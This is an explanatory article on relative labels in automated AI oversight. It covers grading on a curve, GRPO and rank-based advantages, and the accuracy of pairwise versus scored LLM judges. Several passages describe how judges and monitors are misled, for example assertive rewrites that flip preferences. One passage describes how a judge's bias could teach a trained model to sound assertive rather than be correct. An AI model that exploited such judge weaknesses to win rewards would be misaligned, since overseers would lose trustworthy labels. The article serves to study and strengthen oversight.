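# Relative labels in automated AI oversight, and how they fail when the data change

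## What a relative label is and where automated oversight uses one

Automated oversight is the use of software, usually other AI models, to check and correct an AI system's outputs. Developers rely on it because a language model (a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time) can produce far more answers than people can read. In a typical pipeline, a model produces outputs, such as answers, code or logs of an agent's actions, and a judge, meaning a model that scores or compares other models' outputs, grades them. Where a task has a checkable result, an ordinary program can do the grading instead, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on the code. Developers then use the grades as labels to train either the model that produced the outputs or a monitor, which is a separate classifier that flags outputs for review while a system is in use.

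Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the loop in which labels are used to train the model being graded. The model answers a set of prompts, a scoring model grades the answers, an optimizer slightly adjusts the model's parameters, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches. People could inspect only a small fraction of the labels in a run that size, so it matters a good deal what a label means.

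An absolute label, such as "this code passes all its tests" or "this answer scores above 0.7", depends only on the output and a standard fixed beforehand. A relative label, such as "third of eight", "among the worst 5%" or "below average", depends on how the output compares with the others in its batch, meaning the set of outputs being compared. In many batches the worst outputs are also the wrong ones, so a relative label can replace an absolute one with less effort. But a batch can easily contain a worst output that is correct, or wrong outputs that are no worse than the rest.

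### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced grading

Educational testing made this distinction long before machine learning did. Norm-referenced grading, such as grading on a curve, compares a student with other students, while criterion-referenced grading compares the student's work with a described skill or body of knowledge. The term "criterion-referenced" comes from the psychologist Robert Glaser, whose 1963 article in *American Psychologist* argued for measures of competence "independent of reference to the performance of others".

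Glaser had a practical reason, which James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a retrospective for teachers. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by ranking each one against earlier trainees. Ranking suited the military, which had limited places and wanted to fill them with the best people. In the late 1950s, Glaser took up programmed instruction, whose designers kept revising their teaching materials until nearly every student learned the lesson. Scores then bunched near the top of the scale. A ranking still put someone last, but even that student had a near-perfect score, so the ranking didn't help in deciding who needed more teaching.

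Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the test words correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. The same student could be at the 78th percentile, the 98th or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group spelled. Popham also insists that only the interpretation of a score is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, not the test itself. The same applies to AI judges. If a judge gives an answer 0.6, that score becomes a criterion-referenced label only when the pipeline compares it with a fixed cutoff, or a norm-referenced label when the pipeline compares it with the other scores in the batch.

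Criterion-referenced grading has its own weak point, which is the choice of a pass mark. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traced how the word "criterion" changed its meaning. Glaser had mostly meant a continuum of proficiency, with a description of what a student can do at each level. Other writers added a pass mark, and by the 1970s many people took the pass mark to be the criterion. An absolute verdict of "acceptable" needs both a scale whose values mean something and a cut on that scale, and Glass thought every known way of choosing the cut was arbitrary. His best evidence came from a study in which eight judges used two established methods to set a passing score for the same 180-question professional examination. One method put the pass mark at 69% of questions correct, the other at 46%. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under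 the stricter mark and 63% under the looser one.

Glass concluded that education should replace "good" and "bad" with "better" and "worse". But he granted that somebody must still decide how large a decline to tolerate before acting, which again requires a cut-off. This is a problem for oversight that relies on comparisons alone, because oversight exists to support such decisions.

A label can be absolute even if its cutoff was originally set by comparing people or cases. California once set the passing score of a high-school proficiency examination at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Glass called this pure norm-referencing, which correctly describes where the score came from. But once the state had fixed the score, later candidates could not change it, so their results were absolute labels in the sense used here. A monitor's alarm level works the same way if engineers compute it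 once from a reference set and then leave it alone, although a fixed standard may still be poorly chosen.

### Four forms of relative label

A percentile threshold marks a fixed share, α, of each batch. The rule sorts the N outputs by score and marks the lowest α × N. With α = 5% and a batch of 1,000, it marks 50 outputs, whether the batch contains three bad ones or three hundred. The base rate, which is the true share of bad outputs, does not affect this number. Glass describes civil-service examinations that worked on the same principle. They had no passing score, and officials counted down the ranked list until they had filled the available jobs.

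**Pairwise preferences.** Here the judge, human or machine, sees two outputs and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into numbers, developers generally use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden strength r and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads an output and returns an estimate of r, by adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the difference between two strengths appears in the formula, so strengths of 3 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as −7 and −8, and the preferences alone cannot determine which scores count as acceptable. The reward model gives each answer a single number, which can look like an absolute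 score even though it comes from comparisons. The opening chapter of the same RLHF Book describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preferences between answers, and then train the first model against the reward model.

**Rank-based rewards.** A rank-based reward keeps only an answer's place in the ordering of its batch. *RankBuffer* (2026), a method for open-ended writing tasks, counts positions q from 0 for the worst answer to G − 1 for the best, where G is the number of answers, and sets

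reward = −1 + 2q / (G − 1)

In a group of five, the rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. *GOPO* (2026) skips the reward and assigns the training signal directly. For a group of G answers, the signal runs from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst in equal steps of 4 / (G − 1). *GOPO* argues that on tasks without a checkable answer, everything in the scores except their order does more harm than good. The drawback is that adjacent answers get the same spacing whether they are close in quality or far apart, and the last-place answer gets the same penalty whether the group is good or bad.

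**Group-normalized advantages.** These need a little more background, because they belong to the training step itself. When a model has produced an answer and received a reward, a policy-gradient method changes the model's parameters according to the rule

change ∝ advantage × (the direction that makes this answer more likely)

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which represents the reward one could have expected. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is. Lambert points out that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so subtracting the same amount from every answer's reward has no net effect on average.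 A good baseline reduces noise in the updates, so training needs fewer samples.

The question is where to get the baseline. In the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, a second network called the value model learns to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about training a model to solve mathematics problems, objected that this network is typically about as large as the model in training and takes up a corresponding amount of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer while the value model must make a prediction at every token. The paper's replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt from the current model and lets their average reward serve as the baseline. Such a set of answers is a group, and G is its size. Each answer then receives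 the group-normalized advantage

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version every token of an answer gets the same value.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. GRPO raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that comparison within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to one question. But GRPO adopted the group mean mainly because it estimates the model's expected score with little computation, and nobody proposed it as a definition of acceptable work.

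### The same answer in two batches

Early in training, a model might produce four answers to the same prompt, which a judge scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 out of 1. The mean is 0.375, so the 0.6 answer has an advantage of +0.225. Dividing this by the scores' standard deviation, 0.148, gives +1.52, so training makes that answer more likely.

Some weeks later, the model has improved and happens to write the same answer again. The judge still gives it 0.6, but the group's scores are now 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.8, so the answer's advantage is −0.2, or −1.63 after dividing by the spread of 0.122. Training now makes the answer less likely, whereas before it made the answer more likely.

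| Label for the answer scoring 0.6 | In {0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6} | In {0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9} |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile threshold, worst 25% | not marked | marked |
| Pairwise preference against the other three | wins all | loses all |
| Rank-based reward, *RankBuffer* | +1 | −1 |
| Rank-based advantage, *GOPO* | +2 | −2 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.225 | −0.2 |
| Group-normalized advantage | +1.52 | −1.63 |
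| Absolute label with a cut at 0.5 | acceptable | acceptable |

Small differences in convention change the exact advantages but not their signs. For the figures in the table, the spread is computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G. *RankBuffer* divides by G − 1, which would give +1.32 and −1.41. A variant called leave-one-out compares each answer with the mean of the others only, so that an answer doesn't affect its own baseline. The unnormalized advantages then become +0.3 and −0.267.

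The negative advantage is appropriate for training, which aims to raise the model's average score. If the model now usually scores around 0.8 on this prompt, shifting probability away from answers scoring 0.6 and towards answers scoring 0.9 raises that average. But the sign only shows whether an answer scored above or below its group's average, not whether the answer is good. If a developer trained a monitor on the negatively labelled answers as examples of bad behaviour, the monitor would learn to treat decent answers as bad. A developer also cannot use the labels to tell whether the model is improving, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, however good or bad the answers are.

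The flip can also happen by chance, which is worse. With only four answers in each group, a model that has not changed could produce both of these batches.

### What can change in a batch

Which answers belong to the batch is partly a design choice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, compare two common versions of the normalized advantage. GRPO takes the mean and the spread over the answers to one prompt, while REINFORCE++ takes them over all the answers to all the prompts in a training batch. If the two groups above belonged to different prompts and a pipeline pooled them, the mean of all eight scores would be 0.5875. Both copies of the 0.6 answer would then get a faint reward, an advantage of +0.0125, or +0.05 after division by the pooled spread, whereas separately one got a clear reward and the other a clear penalty. Liu and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about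 whether to divide by the spread at all.

A relative label also depends on how many outputs are compared. In a batch of eight, 5% is 0.4 of an output, so a rule that marks the worst 5% must in practice mark either none or one, which is 12.5%. Small groups are common in training too, because every extra answer takes more computation. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt in their experiments, and the mean of eight rewards is a rough estimate of what the model usually achieves.

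A relative label also depends on how difficult the prompt is for the model. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the simplest case, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper defines a prompt's success rate p as the chance that the current model answers it correctly, and in most of the analysis a prompt is hard when p is below one half and easy when p is above. Before any division by the spread, a correct answer earns +0.875 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, and +0.125 if seven of the eight are correct. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, and the labels are the same for complete success and complete failure. For a percentile threshold, the base rate corresponds to difficulty, and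 it can rise or fall without changing the number of marks.

In a real pipeline, these things tend to change together. Training raises success rates, so groups that used to be mixed become uniformly good. A change in the mix of users brings different prompts into the monitor's batch, and perhaps a different share of bad cases. These changes can alter an output's label even when the output stays the same.

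Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Two papers favor relative labels. *RRC* (2026) has judges rank answers on the assumption that ranking is their strength, and *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that a ranking model picked answers at least as well as a scoring model. Yang and colleagues are more cautious and consider comparison within a group sound once its statistics have been corrected, above all for the systematic errors of small groups on hard and easy prompts. The view closest to Glaser's is that labels need a fixed standard, or at least an anchor, a reference point that ties relative scores to "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because comparing outputs with one another cannot show that any of them is good enough.

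## The case for relative labels, and whether judges compare better than they score

Supporters of relative labels argue that scores are unreliable. A judge's scores can drift when a developer updates the judge, rewords its prompt or gives it longer answers. The model in training changes too, so a cutoff that separated good answers from bad ones early in training may later let everything through. Comparing answers within a batch can avoid both problems, because the same judge sees every answer at about the same time, and an error that affects them all equally doesn't change how they compare.

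### What a harsher judge can and cannot change

Take the early batch from the previous section, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the judge grows harsher and takes 0.2 off every score. The best answer now scores 0.4, so it fails the absolute cut at 0.5 that it used to pass. Its group-normalized advantage is still +1.52, because the group's mean has fallen by the same 0.2 and the spread hasn't moved. If the judge instead halves every score, the answer's distance from the mean and the spread both halve, and their ratio stays the same. For any shift b and any positive factor a,

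((a × reward + b) − (a × mean + b)) / (a × spread) = (reward − mean) / spread

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a study of reinforcement learning from comparisons alone, proves that a rank-based advantage stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the outcomes, while group-normalized advantages stay the same only under shifts and positive rescalings. Suppose the judge's scores change from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 to their squares, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.36. The order is the same, but the second-best answer moves from just above the group's mean to just below it, and its group-normalized advantage falls from +0.17 to −0.02. Its rank-based advantage from *GOPO* is +0.67 both times.

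| Label | Same amount added to every score | Every score multiplied by the same positive number | Any other change that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile threshold | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Pairwise preference read off the scores | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rank-based reward | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Reward minus group mean | unchanged | size changes, sign stays | sign can change |
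| Group-normalized advantage | unchanged | unchanged | sign can change |
| Absolute label with a fixed cut | can change | can change | can change |

Relative labels protect only against distortions that the whole batch shares. In GRPO the batch is one prompt's group, so a judge can be harsher on one prompt than on another without affecting the labels. A pipeline that pools prompts into one batch loses that protection. If the judge becomes harsher only on long answers, the group's labels will penalize length, whatever form they take.

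The scores also have to preserve the order of the answers. If a judge gives every decent answer a 9, ranking the scores can't recover the order of those answers.

Ranks can also favor the wrong option because they ignore the size of a difference. In an example from Yu, one option always yields 0, while the other yields 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second option wins 90% of the comparisons, so training on comparisons favors it even though it is worse on average. Yu warns that comparisons alone will underweight rare, large losses, which are often the most important ones for oversight to catch.

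### A fixed threshold that collapsed

In *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed threshold first and gave it up. They train models to answer questions about images, such as reading values off a chart, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answers. Basic GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but their method, PACE, gives more of it to the tokens that decided the result.

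PACE finds those tokens with a teacher, a recent copy of the model that has the correct answer in its prompt. The teacher is uninformative on some answers, so PACE computes a confidence score for each answer. The score measures how much better the teacher predicts the answer's text when it has the right solution and the image than when it has a wrong solution, no image, or both. This score sets a mixing rate, which controls how much the teacher's token scores count.

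In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence score with a fixed threshold. But the teacher is a copy of a model that keeps changing, so overall confidence shifted during training, and the mixing rate saturated and no longer varied between answers.

The replacement compares each confidence score with the batch median, the "current water level". PACE subtracts the median from the score, divides by the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), caps the result at 3 in either direction, and maps it to a mixing rate between 0.15 and 0.65. In the main run, raw confidence rose from 0.23 to 0.34 while the middle 80% of mixing rates stayed between 0.30 and 0.57. The median rate stayed at 0.40, which the formula all but guarantees because it assigns the midpoint of the range to an answer at the batch median.

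An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.47% over five benchmarks with the adaptive rate, compared with 57.30% when every answer had the same rate of 0.40. Zhang and colleagues argue against using a running estimate over past batches because it would lag behind the model. When fewer than four answers in a batch have usable confidence scores, PACE gives them all a neutral value instead of comparing them.

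This is good evidence that a fixed threshold can fail on a quantity that changes, although Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the version that failed. However, the relative label here only determines how strongly to apply a refinement. A program with a fixed standard still checks which answers are correct.

### Training on ranks

The argument for using ranks alone is that a reward model trained on pairs gets the order of answers right more reliably than the size of the gaps, as *GOPO* points out. *From Absolute to Relative* supports this with a derivation. If the preferred answer in a pair leads by δ points, the training loss is log(1 + e^(−δ)), and its slope is

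1 / (1 + e^(−δ)) − 1

The slope is negative for every finite lead. At a lead of 1 it is −0.27 and at a lead of 5 it is −0.007, so the pressure to widen the gap weakens but never stops. (Conflicting preferences over similar pairs would push back, so scores need not run away in practice.)

Extreme scores distort the group's mean. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 20. The mean is 6.5, so the second-best answer gets a group-normalized advantage of −0.45 under GRPO. Under *GOPO* it gets +0.67. The positive label is better if the 20 is a mistake, but if that answer really is far better than the rest, training should discourage the other three, as GRPO does.

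*GOPO* tested its method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt. For summarization and chat, GPT-5 compared answers from models trained for the same number of steps with either ranks or GRPO. The rank-trained 8B model won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summarization and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the checkpoint and sampling settings. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

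Some of that speed may come from larger updates. Dividing by the spread gives GRPO's advantages an average square of 1, whereas eight evenly spaced values from −2 to +2 have an average square of 1.71. *GOPO* derives this ratio, 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), and connects it to the model's faster movement away from its starting point. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would help separate the effect of ranking from that of larger updates. Both methods use relative labels, so the experiment does not test whether comparison beats a fixed standard.

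*From Absolute to Relative* changes the reward model as well. Its ranking reward model reads four answers together and outputs their order. For writing tasks, the order alone determines the reward. For mathematics and logic, the main version adds a small bonus for rank to a program's verdict on correctness:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(R / r − 1)

Here r is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best, and R is the worst rank in the group. The bonus is always below 0.1, so a wrong answer can never overtake a correct one. A further rule stops a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001, even if it ranks last in a strong group. The method therefore includes an absolute standard.

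With this reward, an 8B model averaged 65.9% on eight mathematics benchmarks and 64.8% on two sets of logic puzzles, compared with 62.9% and 54.3% with GRPO. But the ranking model's judgment accounts for only part of such gains. In one test on a smaller model, the researchers kept correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise shuffled the ranks at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled ranks and 38.0% with the real ones, so the shuffled ranks were enough for 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained.

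The ranking method's lead over GRPO also depended on the number of answers per prompt. With eight answers, it led by 55.3% to 54.3%, but with sixteen, both methods averaged 55.4%. Larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can learn from more of them.

The writing results isolate the effect of ranking more cleanly. The researchers replaced the scores from two existing reward models with the ranks those scores implied. Results on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, rose from 72.88 to 73.64 with one model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. The result with the new ranking model was much higher, at 81.33, but that run changed the reward model and its training data as well as the format.

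*From Absolute to Relative* also ran GRPO with a constant baseline of 0.5 instead of the group's mean. Performance dropped clearly and training became less stable. The likely cause is extra noise, since a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The result supports using the group's mean as a training baseline, but it is not evidence that the mean is a good standard for acceptable work.

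Yu asked what training loses by discarding magnitudes when exact scores are available. On four simulated control tasks, training on comparisons did not perform significantly differently from GRPO with exact scores. This established equivalence on only one task, because results varied too much on the other three. PPO, which had exact scores and a value model, did about three times as well as plain comparisons on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

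### Do judges compare better than they score?

The case for ranks is much stronger if a judge's comparisons are more accurate than its scores. Yu tested this with LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. The test used 2,046 text descriptions of flights from five stages of training. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of descriptions, and compared descriptions in pairs. The simulation's reward determined which flight was better, and a tie counted as half right.

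| Judge | Accuracy, scoring each | Accuracy, ranking the group | Accuracy, comparing two | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge ranked a little better than the weaker one but scored a little worse. Its scores bunched at the ends of the scale; it gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. When it ranked, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

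Most of the gap between the formats comes from these ties. If ties count as half right, Flash-Lite's scores must have been right on about 63% of the pairs that they did separate, which is close to its accuracy when ranking. The same calculation gives about 61% for Flash, still some way below its 65.7%. (The pairs that scores can separate are probably easier than average, so this understates the advantage of ranking.)

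The low overall accuracy is partly due to the reward. Both judges were essentially perfect when one of the two landers had crashed, but they agreed with the simulation only 62–66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. Most of the landers that ran out of time were standing still on both legs with their engines firing slightly. The simulation gave them no landing bonus because their engines were on, but the judges' instructions didn't mention engines.

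*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also found that most pairs tied. GPT-5, scoring answers from 0 to 100, gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. It then directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was known to be better. It chose a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy, ranging from 66.3% on small differences to 94.1% on large ones. GPT-5 could therefore often tell apart answers it had scored equally, and the paper attributes much of the problem to the coarseness of the scores.

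If coarse scores are the problem, better-calibrated scores might fix it without any comparisons. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In that study, comparison had an advantage over separate scoring, but the advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers, and it disappeared after recalibration.

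A third option is to have the judge score a whole group together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AffectOmni* while training a model to interpret emotions in video. When their judge scored answers separately, over 73% of scores fell between 9 and 10. Joint scoring raised the variation within groups, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, from 0.049 to 0.138. Benchmark accuracy rose from 69.78% to 71.89%. However, Wang and colleagues also report 69.78% for a run without one of their two new rewards, so the scoring format may not account for the whole gain. They also prompted the judge to give differentiated scores, which would widen the spread even among equally good answers.

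### Comparisons are easier to mislead

Judges that more often prefer one answer to another can also do so for bad reasons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges from the Llama and Qwen families, two with 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion. Each judge chose between two chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts, including any errors, unchanged. The rewriting flipped the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

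The gap was similar for small and large judges. But a low flip rate does not prove that scoring is accurate, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would never flip.

Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues counters the objection that scoring avoids the distraction by ignoring quality. It used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. When both answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time. When asked to compare the answers, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. The researchers then paired an answer that followed the rules with an assertive one that broke some of them. When the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, the larger judges became much less accurate at comparing, while their accuracy at scoring held steady.

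These tasks suit scoring unusually well because a judge can count broken rules without seeing a second answer. Essays and summaries have nothing as easy to count. The judges are also older than those in Yu's test, and the study excluded GPT models. Still, the effect is large and can change conclusions about whole models. When the researchers made the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive, the chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on separate scores.

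### How both findings can hold

Comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, which can help or hurt. In a made-up case where it helps, two plainly written answers deserve 7.1 and 6.9 out of 10. A judge that scores in whole numbers gives both a 7, so the better answer gets no extra credit, but a judge that compares them picks the better one.

Now someone rewrites the weaker answer in an assertive tone, which adds 0.3 to the judge's impression of it. The scores are still 7 and 7, but the comparison now favors the weaker answer, 7.2 to 7.1. If the answers had deserved 8 and 5, the tone would have changed neither result. In this example, scoring and comparison differ only because the scores are rounded. With real judges, seeing two answers side by side may also make a difference in tone more noticeable, and Tripathi and colleagues suggest that comparison amplifies such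 small differences.

An irrelevant feature that all the answers share equally doesn't distort a comparison, for the same reason that a harsher judge doesn't. But when answers differ in the feature and are otherwise close, the judge prefers the same kind of answer in batch after batch.

Mistakes on close pairs are harmless in training only if they are not biased in one direction. Yu calculates that when a judge gets a comparison wrong with probability q, its label keeps on average a fraction 1 − 2q of the correct signal, so a 25% error rate on every pair halves the signal. In LunarLander, such errors reduced the final return of the basic comparison method from 262 to 70. When a similar share of wrong labels was concentrated in near-ties, the return was 258. Errors in near-ties do little harm because either answer is almost as good as the other, and comparisons with large gaps keep nearly their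 full weight.

A judge that often favored whichever flight it saw first also did little damage, and the return was 250. The bias averages out because the order of presentation is unrelated to what the model did.

Errors caused by a judge's preference for assertive answers don't average out, because the model in training controls how assertive its answers are. Yu's result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the size of the gap, and this preference breaks that assumption. Suppose eight answers are about equally good and the judge tends to rank the most assertive one first. A rank-based advantage running from −2 to +2 gives that answer the full +2, however small the real difference. Repeated over thousands of groups, this would teach the model to sound assertive. If the judge scored each answer separately, the eight would more often tie, and the model would learn nothing from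 them. For oversight, that is usually better than teaching the model to sound assertive.

### What to check before relying on comparisons

The most important check is the judge's accuracy on pairs like those in the pipeline. Average agreement can overstate or understate this accuracy. Brocai and Becker (2026) show in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that common reliability tests, such as whether a judge's choice changes when the order of two answers is reversed, mostly measure performance on pairs that are close in quality. Errors on these pairs do little to reduce the accuracy of an overall ranking. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting a judge's performance separately by the size of the quality gap between the answers.

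A good result on easy pairs can be just as misleading. Yu added a requirement to LunarLander that the spacecraft finish on the left half of the landing pad, and used Flash-Lite's comparisons for training. Before training, Flash-Lite had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs, but in all five training runs the spacecraft crashed in every episode.

The test pairs were unlike those the judge saw early in training, when almost every comparison was between two crashes. The descriptions also left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. After Yu added those details, all five runs learned to finish on the left. But only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% for error-free comparisons at the same intervals. The judge was still right only 53% of the time when comparing crashes of nearly equal quality. A developer therefore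 needs to sample test pairs from the current stage of training and repeat the test as the model changes.

Developers should also test how the judge handles equally good answers. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of search results. The Gemma model declared a tie in 43.7% of comparisons and was right in 89.5% of the rest. Tripathi and colleagues found ties in only 2–7% of comparisons between equal answers, so developers need to measure the tie rate for each judge and prompt. If a judge rarely declares ties, small gaps in its rankings mean little. If it does declare them, the pipeline should keep them instead of forcing an order.

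To test for distraction, a developer can rewrite a sample of losing answers in a different tone or at a different length and count how many now win. The features to try first are those the model is starting to produce more often. If many preferences flip, scoring each answer separately is safer wherever the task has clear criteria. Where fine differences still matter, the pipeline can judge correctness first and then compare only answers with the same verdict, as *From Absolute to Relative* does. This limits the effect of distraction, although tone can still decide how correct answers are ranked.

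When a judge ranks a whole group at once, the order of two answers may depend on which others are present. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by showing Llama 3 judges three answers, then replacing one of them. The preference between the remaining two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on the replaced answer's position in the list. The invariance of ranks does not prevent these reversals, because it depends on the judge's view of two answers staying the same when a third one changes.

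## The case for keeping the comparison and correcting its statistics

In a small group of answers, luck alone can decide whether training rewards or penalizes an answer. Some researchers treat this as an estimation problem. If the baseline were exactly the reward the model can expect on a prompt, the label would no longer depend on luck and would show whether an answer is better or worse than the model's usual work on that prompt. On this view, developers should keep comparing answers but estimate the baseline more accurately.

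Yang and colleagues give the argument a precise form for rewards of 1 (correct) and 0 (wrong). If the model's success rate on a prompt is p, the true advantage of a correct answer is 1 − p and that of a wrong answer is −p. GRPO doesn't know p, so it uses the share of correct answers in the group. (The calculations below leave out GRPO's division by the spread, which has effects of its own but does not remove this problem.)

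### Why mixed groups misstate difficulty

Over all the groups a model could produce, the share of correct answers averages exactly p, so the baseline is unbiased. But the model learns only from mixed groups, which contain at least one answer of each kind, and not from silent groups, whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The chance of getting a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

On a hard prompt, most silent groups are all wrong. Leaving them out raises the average share of correct answers among the groups that remain. Yang and colleagues calculate this average as

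average baseline in mixed groups = (p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

The numerator is the overall average, p, minus the contribution of the all-correct groups. The all-wrong groups add nothing to that average, so removing them changes only the denominator. The result is above p for hard prompts, below p for easy ones, and equal to p only when p is one half.

Take a group of eight and a success rate of 0.1. All eight answers are wrong 43% of the time (0.9^8), so 43% of groups are silent. In the mixed groups, the baseline averages 0.176 instead of 0.1. Yang and colleagues also derive the average advantage in mixed groups for each kind of answer:

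correct answer: (G − 1)(1 − p) / (G × (1 − p^(G−1)))

wrong answer: −(G − 1)p / (G × (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)))

With these numbers, a correct answer with a true advantage of 0.9 gets 0.7875 on average, and a wrong answer with a true advantage of −0.1 gets −0.168.

On very hard prompts, the baseline is too high in every mixed group. A mixed group has at least one correct answer, so its share of correct answers is at least 1/G, and p may be lower than that.

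| Answers per group | Silent groups at p = 0.1 | Average baseline in mixed groups at p = 0.1 | Chance that a mixed group's baseline is too high, p below 0.25 | The same, p below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.29 | 100% | 78% |
| 6 | 53% | 0.21 | 83% | 69% |
| 8 | 43% | 0.18 | 78% | 64% |

The last two columns are from Yang and colleagues, who assume that all success rates in the range are equally common. The baseline is too low for easy prompts as often as it is too high for hard ones.

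### How much of the gap is only scale

Part of the gap arises because a correct answer raises its own baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, likens this to being "graded on a curve that includes your own score". The leave-one-out baseline avoids it, but as *Le Critique* (2026) points out, the resulting advantages differ from the usual ones only by a constant factor:

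leave-one-out advantage = G / (G − 1) × (reward − group mean)

For a group of eight, the factor is 8/7. Multiplying 0.7875 by 8/7 gives 0.9, the correct answer's true advantage. But the same correction moves the wrong answer's average from −0.168 to −0.192, even further from its true advantage of −0.1.

| Answer (p = 0.1, G = 8) | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, all groups |
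|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.9 | +0.7875 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.192 | −0.1 |

The last column shows why a wrong answer averages −0.1. A wrong answer is in a mixed group only if at least one of the other seven answers is correct, which happens 52% of the time. It then gets −0.192 on average. The other 48% of the time, all eight answers are wrong and it gets zero. The extra penalty in mixed groups exactly makes up for the missing penalty in all-wrong groups.

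On this prompt, rescaling causes the correct answer's entire shortfall. The wrong answer's excess penalty comes from looking only at mixed groups, and the rescaling hides some of it.

The rescaling does little harm because it shrinks every advantage by the same fraction, on hard and easy prompts alike. *Le Critique* therefore calls the bias "luckily not too problematic". *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) adds that AdamW and Muon, two common optimizers, make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. A uniform factor of 7/8 therefore changes very little. *What Broke & Why* tells developers to expect only modest improvements from leave-one-out at reasonable group sizes.

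### Whether leaving out silent groups harms training

The other part of the gap depends on difficulty, but it is less serious than that suggests. Training adds up the updates from many groups, and a silent group adds zero whether or not it is counted, so the relevant quantity is the average update over all groups.

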